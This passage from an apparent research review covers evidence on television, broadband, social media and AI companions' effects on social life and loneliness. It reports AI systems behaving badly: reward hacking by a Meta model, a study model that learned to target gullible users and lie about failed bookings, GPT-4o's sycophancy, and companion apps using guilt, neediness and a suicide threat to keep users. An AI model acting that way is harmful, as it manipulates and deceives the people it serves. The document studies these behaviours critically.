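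In *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, Olken (2009) found a better comparison in Indonesia. Broadcasters there put their transmitters near big cities, and mountains can weaken the signal in one village but not in a nearby one. Olken surveyed about 600 villages in East and Central Java in 2003 and 2004 and compared villages within the same district. He adjusted for altitude, distance from towns and the groups each village had in 1990, before private television arrived.

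With each extra channel, people watched about seven more minutes of television a day and listened to about seven more minutes of radio, since places with good television reception tend to have good radio reception too. The average village had 179 social groups, and villages with an extra channel had about 7% fewer. Attendance at group meetings was also 11% lower per adult. Neighbourhood associations, school committees and volunteer work parties declined the most. Savings clubs, whose members pay into a pot and take turns to receive it, fell by 14%. Religious groups, mostly for Koran study, showed no significant change.

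Olken found no sign that people who skipped meetings were watching television at a friend's house instead. Visits among friends and neighbours also seemed to fall, though the drop was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. It was largest for visits to and from households without a television.

Most of the extra viewing and listening time must have come from something other than meetings, unless people had the radio on while they worked. Fourteen minutes a day comes to about 21 hours over three months, while an 11% fall in attendance is only about one meeting per adult over the same period. Groups may also have shrunk because villagers were less trusting. The share who said that people in general can be trusted was about four percentage points lower with each extra channel, against an average of 25%.

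Olken also used the spread of private television across rural Indonesia after 1993. Each channel that a district gained lowered the share of people who took part in any social organization by 2.4 percentage points, compared with places that gained fewer. But this national analysis relies on a census in which village heads reported which channels were available. When Olken used the census answers for the Java villages instead of his own survey, the effects on viewing time and on the number of groups disappeared. He suspects that the census question was too loose because it asked whether a village could receive a channel, not whether the picture was clear enough to watch. That explanation is plausible, but the problem makes the national results a weaker check on the Javanese ones.

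### Broadband in Britain

*Broadband Internet and Social Capital* (Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues, 2021) uses the layout of the British telephone network to study the effect of faster internet. Early broadband ran over copper telephone lines, whose signal weakens with distance from the local exchange. The network dates from the 1930s, when distance from the exchange didn't affect phone calls. When broadband took off around 2005, people near an exchange therefore got faster internet for reasons unrelated to their social lives. The researchers looked at how each person's participation changed after 2005, using a household survey that had followed the same people since the 1990s. The main analysis included almost 20,000 of them.

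Living 1.8 kilometres closer to the exchange reduced the likelihood of belonging to or taking part in a civic organization by 4.7%. This is a relative fall, from about 28% of people to 27%. Some kinds of organization lost much more than others:

- Participation in political parties fell by 19%, although fewer than 3% of people took part to begin with.
- Voluntary service groups lost about 10%.
- Trade unions lost about 4%, and the evidence for this is weaker.
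- Professional associations, whose activities mostly take place around work, showed no significant change.

Geraci and colleagues found that faster internet had no significant effect on whether people met friends or talked to neighbours at least once or twice a week, or on trips to the cinema, concerts or theatre. About 46% of people met friends that often, and the margin of error rules out a change of more than about one percentage point for each 1.8 kilometres of distance. The questions about friends stopped in 2008, so they cover broadband's early years but not the later growth of social media.

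The size of the civic effect is harder to accept. In the same data, living 1.8 kilometres closer to an exchange raised the chance of having broadband at home by only about 0.9 percentage points but lowered civic participation by 1.3 points. If distance affected participation only by changing who had broadband, more people would have stopped participating than gained a connection.

Two explanations could reconcile the numbers. A faster line could change the habits of people who would have had broadband anyway, and Geraci and colleagues warn that many respondents didn't know whether their connection counted as broadband. Still, the data show the link from distance to participation more clearly than the steps in between.

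A similar accident happened in East Germany, where the telephone company installed glass-fibre lines that later proved incompatible with broadband. Bauernschuster and colleagues used this accident in a 2014 study and found that broadband had almost no effect on social engagement. Geraci and colleagues suggest that the British and German results differ because people used the internet differently. In 2005, British users were more inclined towards shopping, games and other entertainment, while Germans were more inclined towards keeping in touch, learning and following public affairs. This explanation is a guess, since there are only two countries to compare, but if it is right, the effect of an internet connection depends heavily on what people do with it.

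### Does online contact replace meetings or lead to them?

According to the displacement hypothesis, time with a medium replaces time with people. The rival view, usually called the stimulation hypothesis, is that online contact increases offline contact, because people use messages to arrange meetings and keep up friendships that would otherwise lapse. Both effects can occur at once, and a study of total time with friends measures only the net effect, so a result of zero could mean that neither occurs or that they cancel out.

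One research team found evidence on both sides within a few years. *Internet paradox* (1998), by Robert Kraut and colleagues, studied 169 people in 73 Pittsburgh households during their first one to two years online. They used the internet heavily to communicate, and communication is usually good for people. Yet greater use was associated with lower social involvement and well-being. Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues describe this effect as small but reliable in *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (2001).

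*Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002) followed 208 people from the original project for three years and found that the negative effects had faded. The researchers thought these participants might have matured as users and changed what they did online. The paper also surveyed 406 people who had recently bought a computer or a television, among whom internet use mostly went with more communication, more social involvement and greater well-being.

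Neither study randomly assigned people to use the internet more or less, so other changes in heavy users' lives could explain either result. In Carnegie Mellon News (2001), Kraut cautioned that research had "not yet led to consensus" on the internet's social effects. The benefits were also uneven. Extraverts and people who already had plenty of support did better with more internet use, while introverts and people with less support did worse. This is some evidence against the hope that a new technology will help isolated people most.

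Hall and Liu (2022), in *Social media use, social displacement, and well-being*, found very little direct or causal evidence that social media takes time from face-to-face contact. They concluded that growing use most likely displaces other media, which matches the pattern in young men's gaming. Hall's university, the University of Kansas, reported in *In-person socialization down, but social media isn't to blame, researcher says* (2022) that face-to-face time in the United States, Britain and Australia was falling steadily well before social media.

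The evidence doesn't fully support the headline. Socializing began to decline long before social media existed, so social media can't have started the decline, but it could have added to it later. The long, steady trend also doesn't by itself explain why socializing has fallen most among young Americans. Few researchers have properly tested whether social media reduces socializing, so the shortage of causal evidence doesn't rule out a real effect.

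Deactivation experiments are a more direct test. They pay randomly chosen users to stop using a product and compare them with users who continue. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) describes one with about 1,700 Facebook users during the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those who deactivated their accounts freed up about an hour a day on average. Their total online activity fell, and they spent more time socializing with family and friends and watching television alone. They reported greater well-being, knew less about the news and held less polarized political views. They also used Facebook much less after the experiment ended.

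So Facebook use had been replacing some time with other people and some time with an older medium. If it had mainly led users to meet their friends, people who left should have seen their friends less. This is stronger evidence of displacement than Hall and Liu's summary suggests, though it comes from one product over four weeks. The people who left also still had friends on Facebook. The gain from leaving alone may differ from the gain to society if everyone left, because users can be caught in a collective trap.

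### Is this another technology panic?

*Ten Myths About the Effect of Social Media Use on Well-Being* describes how people once assumed that radio serials, comic books, cinema and arcade games were harmful, particularly to the young. The psychologist Amy Orben calls this pattern the "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics". A new technology spreads, parents and politicians become alarmed, and researchers start almost from scratch, asking much the same questions as they did about the last one. Before they have good answers, a newer technology arrives and the process starts again. If Orben is right, people would be worried about AI companions by now whether or not companions did any harm, so the worry is weak evidence of harm.

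The early internet research fits this pattern well. The first study found harm among new users, and within three years the harm had mostly gone. Television fits less well, because Olken found fewer groups and lower attendance at meetings in villages with better reception, decades after television had stopped being new. The British broadband results are similar, though their size is in doubt, as mentioned earlier. Past panics are a good reason to demand evidence about the next technology, but they don't show that the earlier fears were all wrong.

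The fears were less accurate about the consequences. Putnam had argued earlier that weaker civic life leads to worse government, and Olken could test this because every village in the Java survey was building a road with public money. Attendance at meetings to plan and supervise the road was about 3% lower with each extra channel. But just as many people spoke, and they were no less likely to raise problems with corruption. Engineers took samples from the finished roads to estimate their actual cost, and found that no more money was missing in villages with better reception, and if anything less.

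A technology can also reduce social activity without causing a national decline. The Indonesian census asked about four types of village group: sports, arts, public service and youth. The average village had 2.8 of the four in 1990 and 3.2 in 2003, a period when private television was spreading. Olken estimates that each new channel made the number 0.014 lower than it would otherwise have been, which is too little to notice in the national trend. Someone looking only at that trend would have concluded that television was harmless or even helpful.

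### When the medium takes the other person's place

Television and radio broadcast to an audience. The internet did some of that too, but email and Facebook mainly connected people with one another. A conversation with an AI companion includes no other person.

Stimulation is less likely with AI companions because it depends on talking to another person. Friends who message each other may decide to meet, but a user can't meet a companion in person. A companion could still increase offline contact indirectly, for instance by encouraging its user to call a friend or by giving a shy person practice at talking.

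AI companions could also displace close friendships, which earlier media mostly left intact. Fast internet in Britain seems to have reduced people's involvement in political parties and volunteer groups but not their contact with friends. One possible reason is that little of what people did online before 2008, other than talking to friends, gave them what a close friend does. An AI companion offers conversation, attention and reassurance at any hour. Someone who gets enough of these from a chatbot may have less reason to call a friend, even with plenty of free time. A time diary might then show little change in leisure but a large change in whom people turn to.

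This is still only an argument, and a similar one has failed before. Geraci and colleagues started from the idea that if one-way television could displace face-to-face contact, the interactive internet might displace even more of it, but they found no loss of contact with friends.

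## What does optimizing for engagement do to an AI companion?

A company can tune an AI companion, reply by reply, to keep its users talking. Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters, did this and published the details. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports conversations up to 70% longer and a rise of more than 30% in the share of new users still active a month later. The chatbot is long outdated, but the method is simple enough to follow from start to finish, and Meta has since used a more elaborate version.

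### The training loop

Chai's system worked in three steps:

1. Software went through past conversations and labelled each chatbot reply. In the version that worked best, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages after it. Nobody had to ask users anything, so labels cost almost nothing, and the company collected 50 million examples.
2. A second, smaller language model, called a reward model, learned to predict the label from the reply and the conversation before it. Its score for a reply r is R(r) = P(the user continues | r, the conversation so far).
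3. The chatbot drafted four replies to each message, and the user saw only the one with the highest score.

The new conversations then provide new labels, and Irvine and colleagues planned to keep retraining both models on them.

Suppose a user writes, late in the evening, that work was awful and she should probably get some sleep. In draft A, the companion wishes her a good night and hopes tomorrow goes better. In draft B, it asks what her boss did this time. Based on millions of earlier conversations, the reward model estimates the chance of two more messages at 30% after A and 65% after B. These probabilities are the rewards, so the system sends her B without considering whether she needs the sleep.

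Filtering can greatly change a chatbot's replies without changing the chatbot. If three in ten of its drafts resemble B, and those always score highest, a filter that sends the highest-scoring of four drafts will send a B-like reply whenever at least one of the four resembles B. The chance of that is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, compared with 30% without the filter.

Chai tested the filter by randomly assigning users to a chatbot with or without it. The 70% figure appears only in the paper's summary. In the detailed results, a reward model trained on 12 million labelled replies lengthened conversations by 51%. The largest gain was 54%, part of which came from switching to a different chatbot. Ten times as much training data added about 11 percentage points. The retention tests followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for 30 days. The 30% gain in retention is relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 new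 users would be active on day 30 without the filter, about 130 would be active with it.

### How Meta trains its characters

Meta's system changes the chatbot itself, not only which of its drafts gets sent. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive models behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal is to improve both the breadth of engagement (how regularly people use the characters) and its depth (how much they use them when they do).

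The main reward came from paid annotators, who compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then made the chatbot more likely to produce high-scoring replies. The team also trained models to predict whether a user would answer within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. The team used these predictions to help select training examples, but the behavioural data were too noisy to serve as the main reward.

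Meta then tested each new model for a week on randomly chosen users. Seven of the eight versions it released after the public launch raised engagement, by as much as 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth compared with the previous version. Some of the gain came from pictures the chatbot sent without being asked.

The eighth version failed because the team had optimized too hard for the reward model's scores. The reward model rated the new version's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high rate, but depth fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had learned to produce what scored highly, including a great many emojis, rather than what users wanted. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. Companions generally have this problem. *Echo-N1* (2025), another paper on training them, explains that a program can check a mathematical answer but not whether a chatbot is good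 company, so developers depend on learned scores that a model can exploit.

Testing on real users caught this failure because it lowered engagement. It would not catch a version that raised engagement at the expense of users' friendships. Nie and colleagues list measures of engagement, safety, general ability, style and how well a new model stays in character, but none of loneliness or time spent with other people. Neither Chai nor Meta reports what users would otherwise have done with the extra time.

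Much less is public about other companies. Nie and colleagues call the development of conversational AI largely opaque. Companies also train a chatbot's personality separately, a process developers call character training. The main trade-offs of this training were still unknown in 2026, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

### Training on approval

Chai and Meta set out to raise engagement. A company can also make a companion more engaging indirectly, by rewarding replies that users approve of, releasing whichever version people use more, or charging in a way that makes attached users profitable.

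Optimizing for users' approval instead of their time can also cause harm. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small model that already had safety training and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as abusing drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but a minority, whom the researchers had written as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from their background and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else good advice.

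The researchers decided in advance what the gullible users would reward, so it is no surprise that the model learned this. It is worrying, though, that the model learned to tell these users from others, even when nothing in their descriptions called them gullible. With 2% of users susceptible, it scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

Countermeasures worked only partly. Adding safety examples made little difference, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but it backfired in a different setting. There, the chatbot had learned to tell users falsely that a failed booking had gone through. After the filtering, it stopped lying and began talking users out of the trip.

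No real people took part, the models were small, and the researchers didn't measure time spent or social withdrawal. Still, if a commercial companion learned to treat its most dependent users differently, it would affect the people with the most to lose while barely changing average outcomes.

A milder problem with user approval reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

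Before release, the small group of users who tried the new version of GPT-4o seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

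This failure came from optimizing for approval, not directly for engagement, and OpenAI's account doesn't report whether people used the flattering version more. But OpenAI tracks usage patterns along with ratings in its tests before release, so engagement can influence which version a company releases even if it plays no part in the training reward.

### What companions do when users say goodbye

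A companion that simply served its users would have little reason to stop them from leaving, so goodbyes are a good place to look for pressure to stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, audited six popular apps. A language model played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a goodbye and recorded the reply, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used emotional manipulation to keep the user there. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies. (The paper's summary calls these "real farewells", but no real user took part in the audit.)

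De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. They could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read such replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent them.

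| Reply to a goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intent to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Curiosity hook ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 15.5% | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint (the character grabs the user's arm) | 13.4% | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer ("You're just going to leave?") | 19.8% | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
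| Guilt about leaving early ("You're leaving already?") | 34.2% | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Neediness ("I exist solely for you, remember?") | 21.1% | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

(Another 3.2% of the manipulative replies ignored the goodbye, and some replies counted under more than one tactic.)

Every tactic kept people talking longer than a neutral reply did, but not because they enjoyed the conversation more. Among those who wrote back after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving and 43% answered politely, as they might with a person. In a follow-up experiment, the curiosity hook raised curiosity but not enjoyment, and it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

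The paper's headline figure, a boost of up to 14 times, seems to refer to the number of messages, which was almost zero to begin with. The most effective tactic added 82 seconds to conversations. In the chat logs studied, users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations. If 37% of those goodbyes get a manipulative reply, and each reply adds about 40 seconds on average, a typical conversation grows by two or three seconds. The effect could be larger for people attached to a companion, who may find it harder to leave than paid participants who were new to it. But the replies would have to work far better on attached users to keep them chatting all evening.

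It is also unclear whether companies tuned their apps to behave this way. De Freitas and colleagues point to commercial incentives, but the apps used the curiosity hook less often than neediness. The curiosity hook kept people longest and didn't measurably increase their intent to quit, while neediness kept them for the shortest time and made many want to quit. Chai, which had published a method for training on engagement, had the lowest rate of the five, though its methods may have changed since 2023. Some of the clinginess may come from the fiction that models learn from, or from characters that users write. Flourish's result suggests that a company can avoid clinginess whatever its cause.

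### How the apps make money

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. All three reward companies for keeping users, but they don't reward exactly the same behaviour. Advertising revenue grows with the time users spend in the app, while income from a flat subscription depends on renewals. Since the company pays for the computing behind every message, a subscriber who chats briefly each day for years may be worth more than one who talks all night and cancels. The audit can't show which model produces more manipulation. The three apps that carried advertising at the time were the two with the highest rates of manipulation and Chai.

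Limits on free messages create another incentive, because the company earns most if users run out when they badly want to continue. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) describes a woman whose AI boyfriend would block her when they argued. Winning him back used up her free messages, and then she had to pay for more.

She was one of 16 people they interviewed who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, almost all of them aged 18 to 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat logs. From these accounts the researchers defined relationship-based deceptive patterns, which are features that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users serve the product's interests instead of their own. The catalogue has three groups:

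- **Manufactured intimacy.** Companions declared love, proposed marriage, took the user's side in every conflict and insisted that they were real.
- **Fostered dependence.** They asked for reassurance, promised always to be there, and ended turn after turn with another question.
- **Violated boundaries.** They picked fights, pushed unwanted sexual talk and acted possessively. One threatened suicide when a user tried to break up with it.

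Some of these behaviours could directly reduce the time users spend with other people. When one woman travelled to see her human boyfriend, her companion sent her notifications asking why she was with someone else. But another companion told its user that going out and talking to people might be good for her, then added that she would always have the companion.

A catalogue from 16 people can't show how common these patterns are. The people who volunteered may also have had unusually intense relationships, and the companion that threatened suicide was a character another user had based on a mentally ill figure in a book. The patterns weren't confined to dedicated companion apps, as six of the 16 had used general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok. One man told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying, and it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once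 his life improved. Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to hold on to users. The paywall is a design decision, but a jealous remark could also be a model's imitation of a jealous partner. To find out whether such behaviour makes people more attached, researchers have to vary it, as they did in the next section's trial of relationship-seeking (AI behaviour that invites a personal bond).

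### Do clingy companions lose their users?

If people leave companions that manipulate them and stay with those that help, companies have a commercial reason to behave well. Chai's own data give this argument some support. Users of the app can press a button to get a different reply, and doing so is a fair sign that the first one disappointed them. In a 30-day test, Irvine and colleagues compared three reward models: one predicted whether the conversation would continue, one predicted whether the user would keep the reply, and one predicted both.

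| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user keeps the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding replies that satisfied users hardly lengthened conversations, but it improved retention twice as much as rewarding replies that kept the conversation going. So a company that wants to keep users for months shouldn't just prolong each conversation. Still, combining the two rewards produced the highest retention, and it lengthened conversations too.

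Retention is also weak evidence of benefit. People may come back because a companion helps them, or because it always agrees with them. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants turned to her companion more often because she could count on it to say that her boyfriend was wrong.

Obvious manipulation does seem to make people want to leave. Needy and coercive replies raised people's intent to quit by 24 to 28 points out of 100. But these are stated intentions about a fictional app, and attached users may put up with more. The curiosity hook had no such effect, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

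People also often miss subtle manipulation. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral, in 11 situations. Participants readily noticed sexualized role-play and false claims of authority but often mistook flattery for politeness. Most resisted the manipulation they recognized, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred it because it was comforting, convenient or entertaining. Competition between apps would therefore probably eliminate threats and guilt trips long before it eliminated flattery.

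Outsiders can't easily check a company's claim that it doesn't optimize for time spent. OpenAI says its training rewards answers that are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. It doesn't mention time spent, but its list is open-ended, and the company looks at usage patterns when it tests a new model. A company could truthfully say that it never trains for time spent and still release whichever version people use most. To check, an outsider would need the test results behind each release, including those for any rejected version that raised use.

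## What do trials that give people an AI companion show?

Outside researchers can't see the companies' release tests, but they can run their own trials, randomly assigning people to talk to a chatbot or do something else.

The results seem to contradict each other, largely because researchers measured loneliness at different times and compared the chatbot with different things. In one trial, a chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as a conversation with a person. In another, it did no better than writing one sentence a day in a journal, and in the largest, it left people lonelier.

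### Relief after 15 minutes

In April 2023, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues paid online workers to spend 15 minutes on one of five activities (*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, 2024). The study's chatbot ran on a version of GPT-3, which is now obsolete.

| Activity | People | Loneliness before (0–100) | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
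| Talking to another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot lowered loneliness by 6.8 points, and a human stranger lowered it by 7.1. Doing nothing was a harsh comparison because people in that group had to sit alone with their thoughts, without a phone or even a pet. YouTube is a fairer comparison, but the evidence that the chatbot lowered loneliness more than YouTube did is weaker than the paper suggests. The fall after the chatbot was statistically significant and the fall after YouTube narrowly missed significance, but that doesn't make the difference between them significant. The published statistics imply a difference of 3.7 points with a standard error of about 2.4, so it could easily be chance.

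In a second experiment, people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a control group only filled in a short daily survey. Loneliness consistently fell in the companion group. More people dropped out of that group (23%, compared with 14% of the control group), but dropout can't explain why those who stayed felt less lonely after a session than before it.

The relief seems to depend on feeling heard. A chatbot prompted to be caring worked better than a general assistant, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, and one prompted to be useless had no effect, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The published claim covers only "momentary feelings of loneliness", so someone could get 15 minutes of relief every evening for a year without becoming less lonely overall.

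### A stranger, a journal and a crossword

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues tested whether the relief accumulates with daily use. They assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Some texted another new student, chosen at random, some texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other two groups, 404 Media reports.

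Sam did improve students' mood straight after a chat, so the trial doesn't contradict the 15-minute result, but this didn't make them less lonely two weeks later. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that Sam showed more empathy than the human partners did, over a similar number of messages. But students showed much less empathy towards Sam than towards a person, and Li suspects that giving support matters as well as getting it.

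A simpler explanation is that a stranger on the same campus can become a friend. A third of the human pairs swapped contact details at the end. The human pairs had also met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, which gave them an advantage over Sam. Most of these students weren't very lonely to begin with, so the trial is weak evidence about people who have nobody else to text.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a commercial AI companion, or playing word games such as *Wordle*. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a scale covering friendships, belonging and satisfaction with daily life), or in how they thought the activity had affected their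 relationships.

That rules out a large effect but not a modest one. With about 78 people in each group, a simple comparison has a good chance of detecting only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more, which would be a lot for ten minutes a day. The groups did differ on wanting company, support or someone to talk to. After one and two weeks, the Replika group scored about 1.9 out of 5 on this, against about 1.5 for the players, but by the third week the difference was no longer significant. The early difference might mean that Replika made people keener to see others, or that it left them feeling short of company.

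People who saw Replika as more humanlike also reported larger effects on their relationships, mostly good ones, but their scores on the social health scale showed no such pattern. The reported effects are people's own judgements of what the chatbot did for them, and nobody randomized how humanlike it seemed.

### The largest trial, and the one about heavy use

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, compared using a chatbot with ordinary life, which neither of those studies did. They asked half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The first group rated the conversations as pleasant but ended up lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov (2026), in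 *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, puts the sample at 12,365 and reports that the first group also spent less time in person with friends and family.

Of these trials, this one comes closest to showing social withdrawal, because it found a change in what people did as well as in how they felt. Its registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), lists real-life interactions as a planned outcome, separate from loneliness.

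The effects could still be small. A trial with about 6,000 people in each group can detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, which no individual would notice, and the paper's summary gives the direction of the effects but not their size. The trial also can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the task. Anyone who has to discuss their personal life every day for a month may start to dwell on it, with or without a chatbot, and testing that would require a comparison group with a journal or a human listener. Fréget told Osmonbekov that AI conversations might sometimes prolong rumination and leave people slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody. If so, people spent less time with friends because the chatbot made them less inclined to go out, not because it filled their evenings, which is what displacement usually means.

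People often cite *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that heavy chatbot use causes loneliness. The team, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. It randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, each pairing a version of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with a kind of topic (personal, non-personal or anything they liked).

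Across all nine conditions, loneliness and socializing both fell very slightly over the month. But every condition included a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes, as the researchers point out.

The better-known result is that people who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, socialized less and were more emotionally dependent on it. The coefficients are small (0.03 for loneliness, −0.05 for socializing and 0.10 for dependence), but the larger problem is that participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might talk to ChatGPT for longer because of it and also finish the month lonelier. The analysis adjusts for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't account for a later break-up. To find out what heavy use does, researchers would have to assign some people to five minutes a day and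 others to an hour.

Participants chose how long to use the chatbot, which also complicates the comparisons that Fang and colleagues did randomize. Voice users were slightly less lonely than text users who had spent the same amount of time. But voice users generally spent longer, about six minutes a day with the engaging voice compared with just over four with text. So a text user who spends six minutes a day is unusually keen, while a voice user who does so is typical. Comparing them brings back some of the self-selection that random assignment had removed.

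### How to set a dose of relationship-seeking

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether companions that invite a personal bond make people more attached to them. They made one chatbot more or less relationship-seeking in measured steps. The most relationship-seeking version expressed emotions, joked, claimed experiences of its own, shared things about itself and showed investment in the user, while the least relationship-seeking version was cold and formal.

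They did this with a steering vector. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector v is another list of the same length. The researchers added a multiple of it to the activations at the 31st layer of Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta:

new activations = old activations + λv

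The dose is the multiplier λ, which sets how strongly the model seeks a relationship with the user. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, at +1 it strongly seeks a relationship, and at −1 it avoids one.

To find v, the team used other language models and Llama itself to write about 16,000 training examples, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. For any reply r, let G(r) be the change in its log-probability when the vector is applied. Training adjusts v so that

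G(seeking reply) − G(avoiding reply)

is positive when the model adds v and negative when it subtracts v. The same vector then works in both directions.

Written instructions to be warm or cold would have been easier to use, but users could undo them. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through ("talk to me like we're close friends"), models given only written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a separate test, 297 people found the chatbot steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence.

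But the vector also increased sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5, a somewhat wider range of λ than the trial used. Participants at the warm end therefore probably got more agreement as well as more warmth, and we can't tell from the trial which of them mattered.

### Liking and wanting

The main trial began with 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender and race. They talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks in spring 2025, and 91% of those who started the conversations stayed to the end. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five doses, to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations.

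The researchers wanted to separate liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but research on addiction has found that people can go on wanting something they enjoy less and less. Participants rated the chatbot after every conversation, which measured liking. The main measure of wanting was a weekly question about how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, which the paper calls separation distress.

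| Outcome (0–100 unless stated) | Warm doses minus cold doses | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 to 4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 | – |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | Stable |
| Felt connected and understood | +10.3 | Gap shrank |
| Sad that conversations had ended | +6.0 | Gap grew |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | Stable |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured before and after |
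| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 | Measured before and after |
| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04 (not significant) | Measured before and after |

In the first conversation, participants rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the 20th, after a month, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so each accounted for about half of the change.

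Meanwhile, separation distress rose by about two points a week on average, and somewhat faster with warm chatbots. By the paper's estimates, the gap between warm and cold chatbots would have widened by a little under three points from the first week to the last. Kirk and colleagues note that excitement also fades while attachment grows in a good friendship. They are concerned because people also felt less understood as the weeks went on, especially by the warm chatbots.

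Some of the rise in measured distress may reflect what people were losing rather than how attached they had become. In the first three weeks, "finished this week" meant a break until Monday, but in the fourth it meant the end of the trial, and most of the rise came in that final week.

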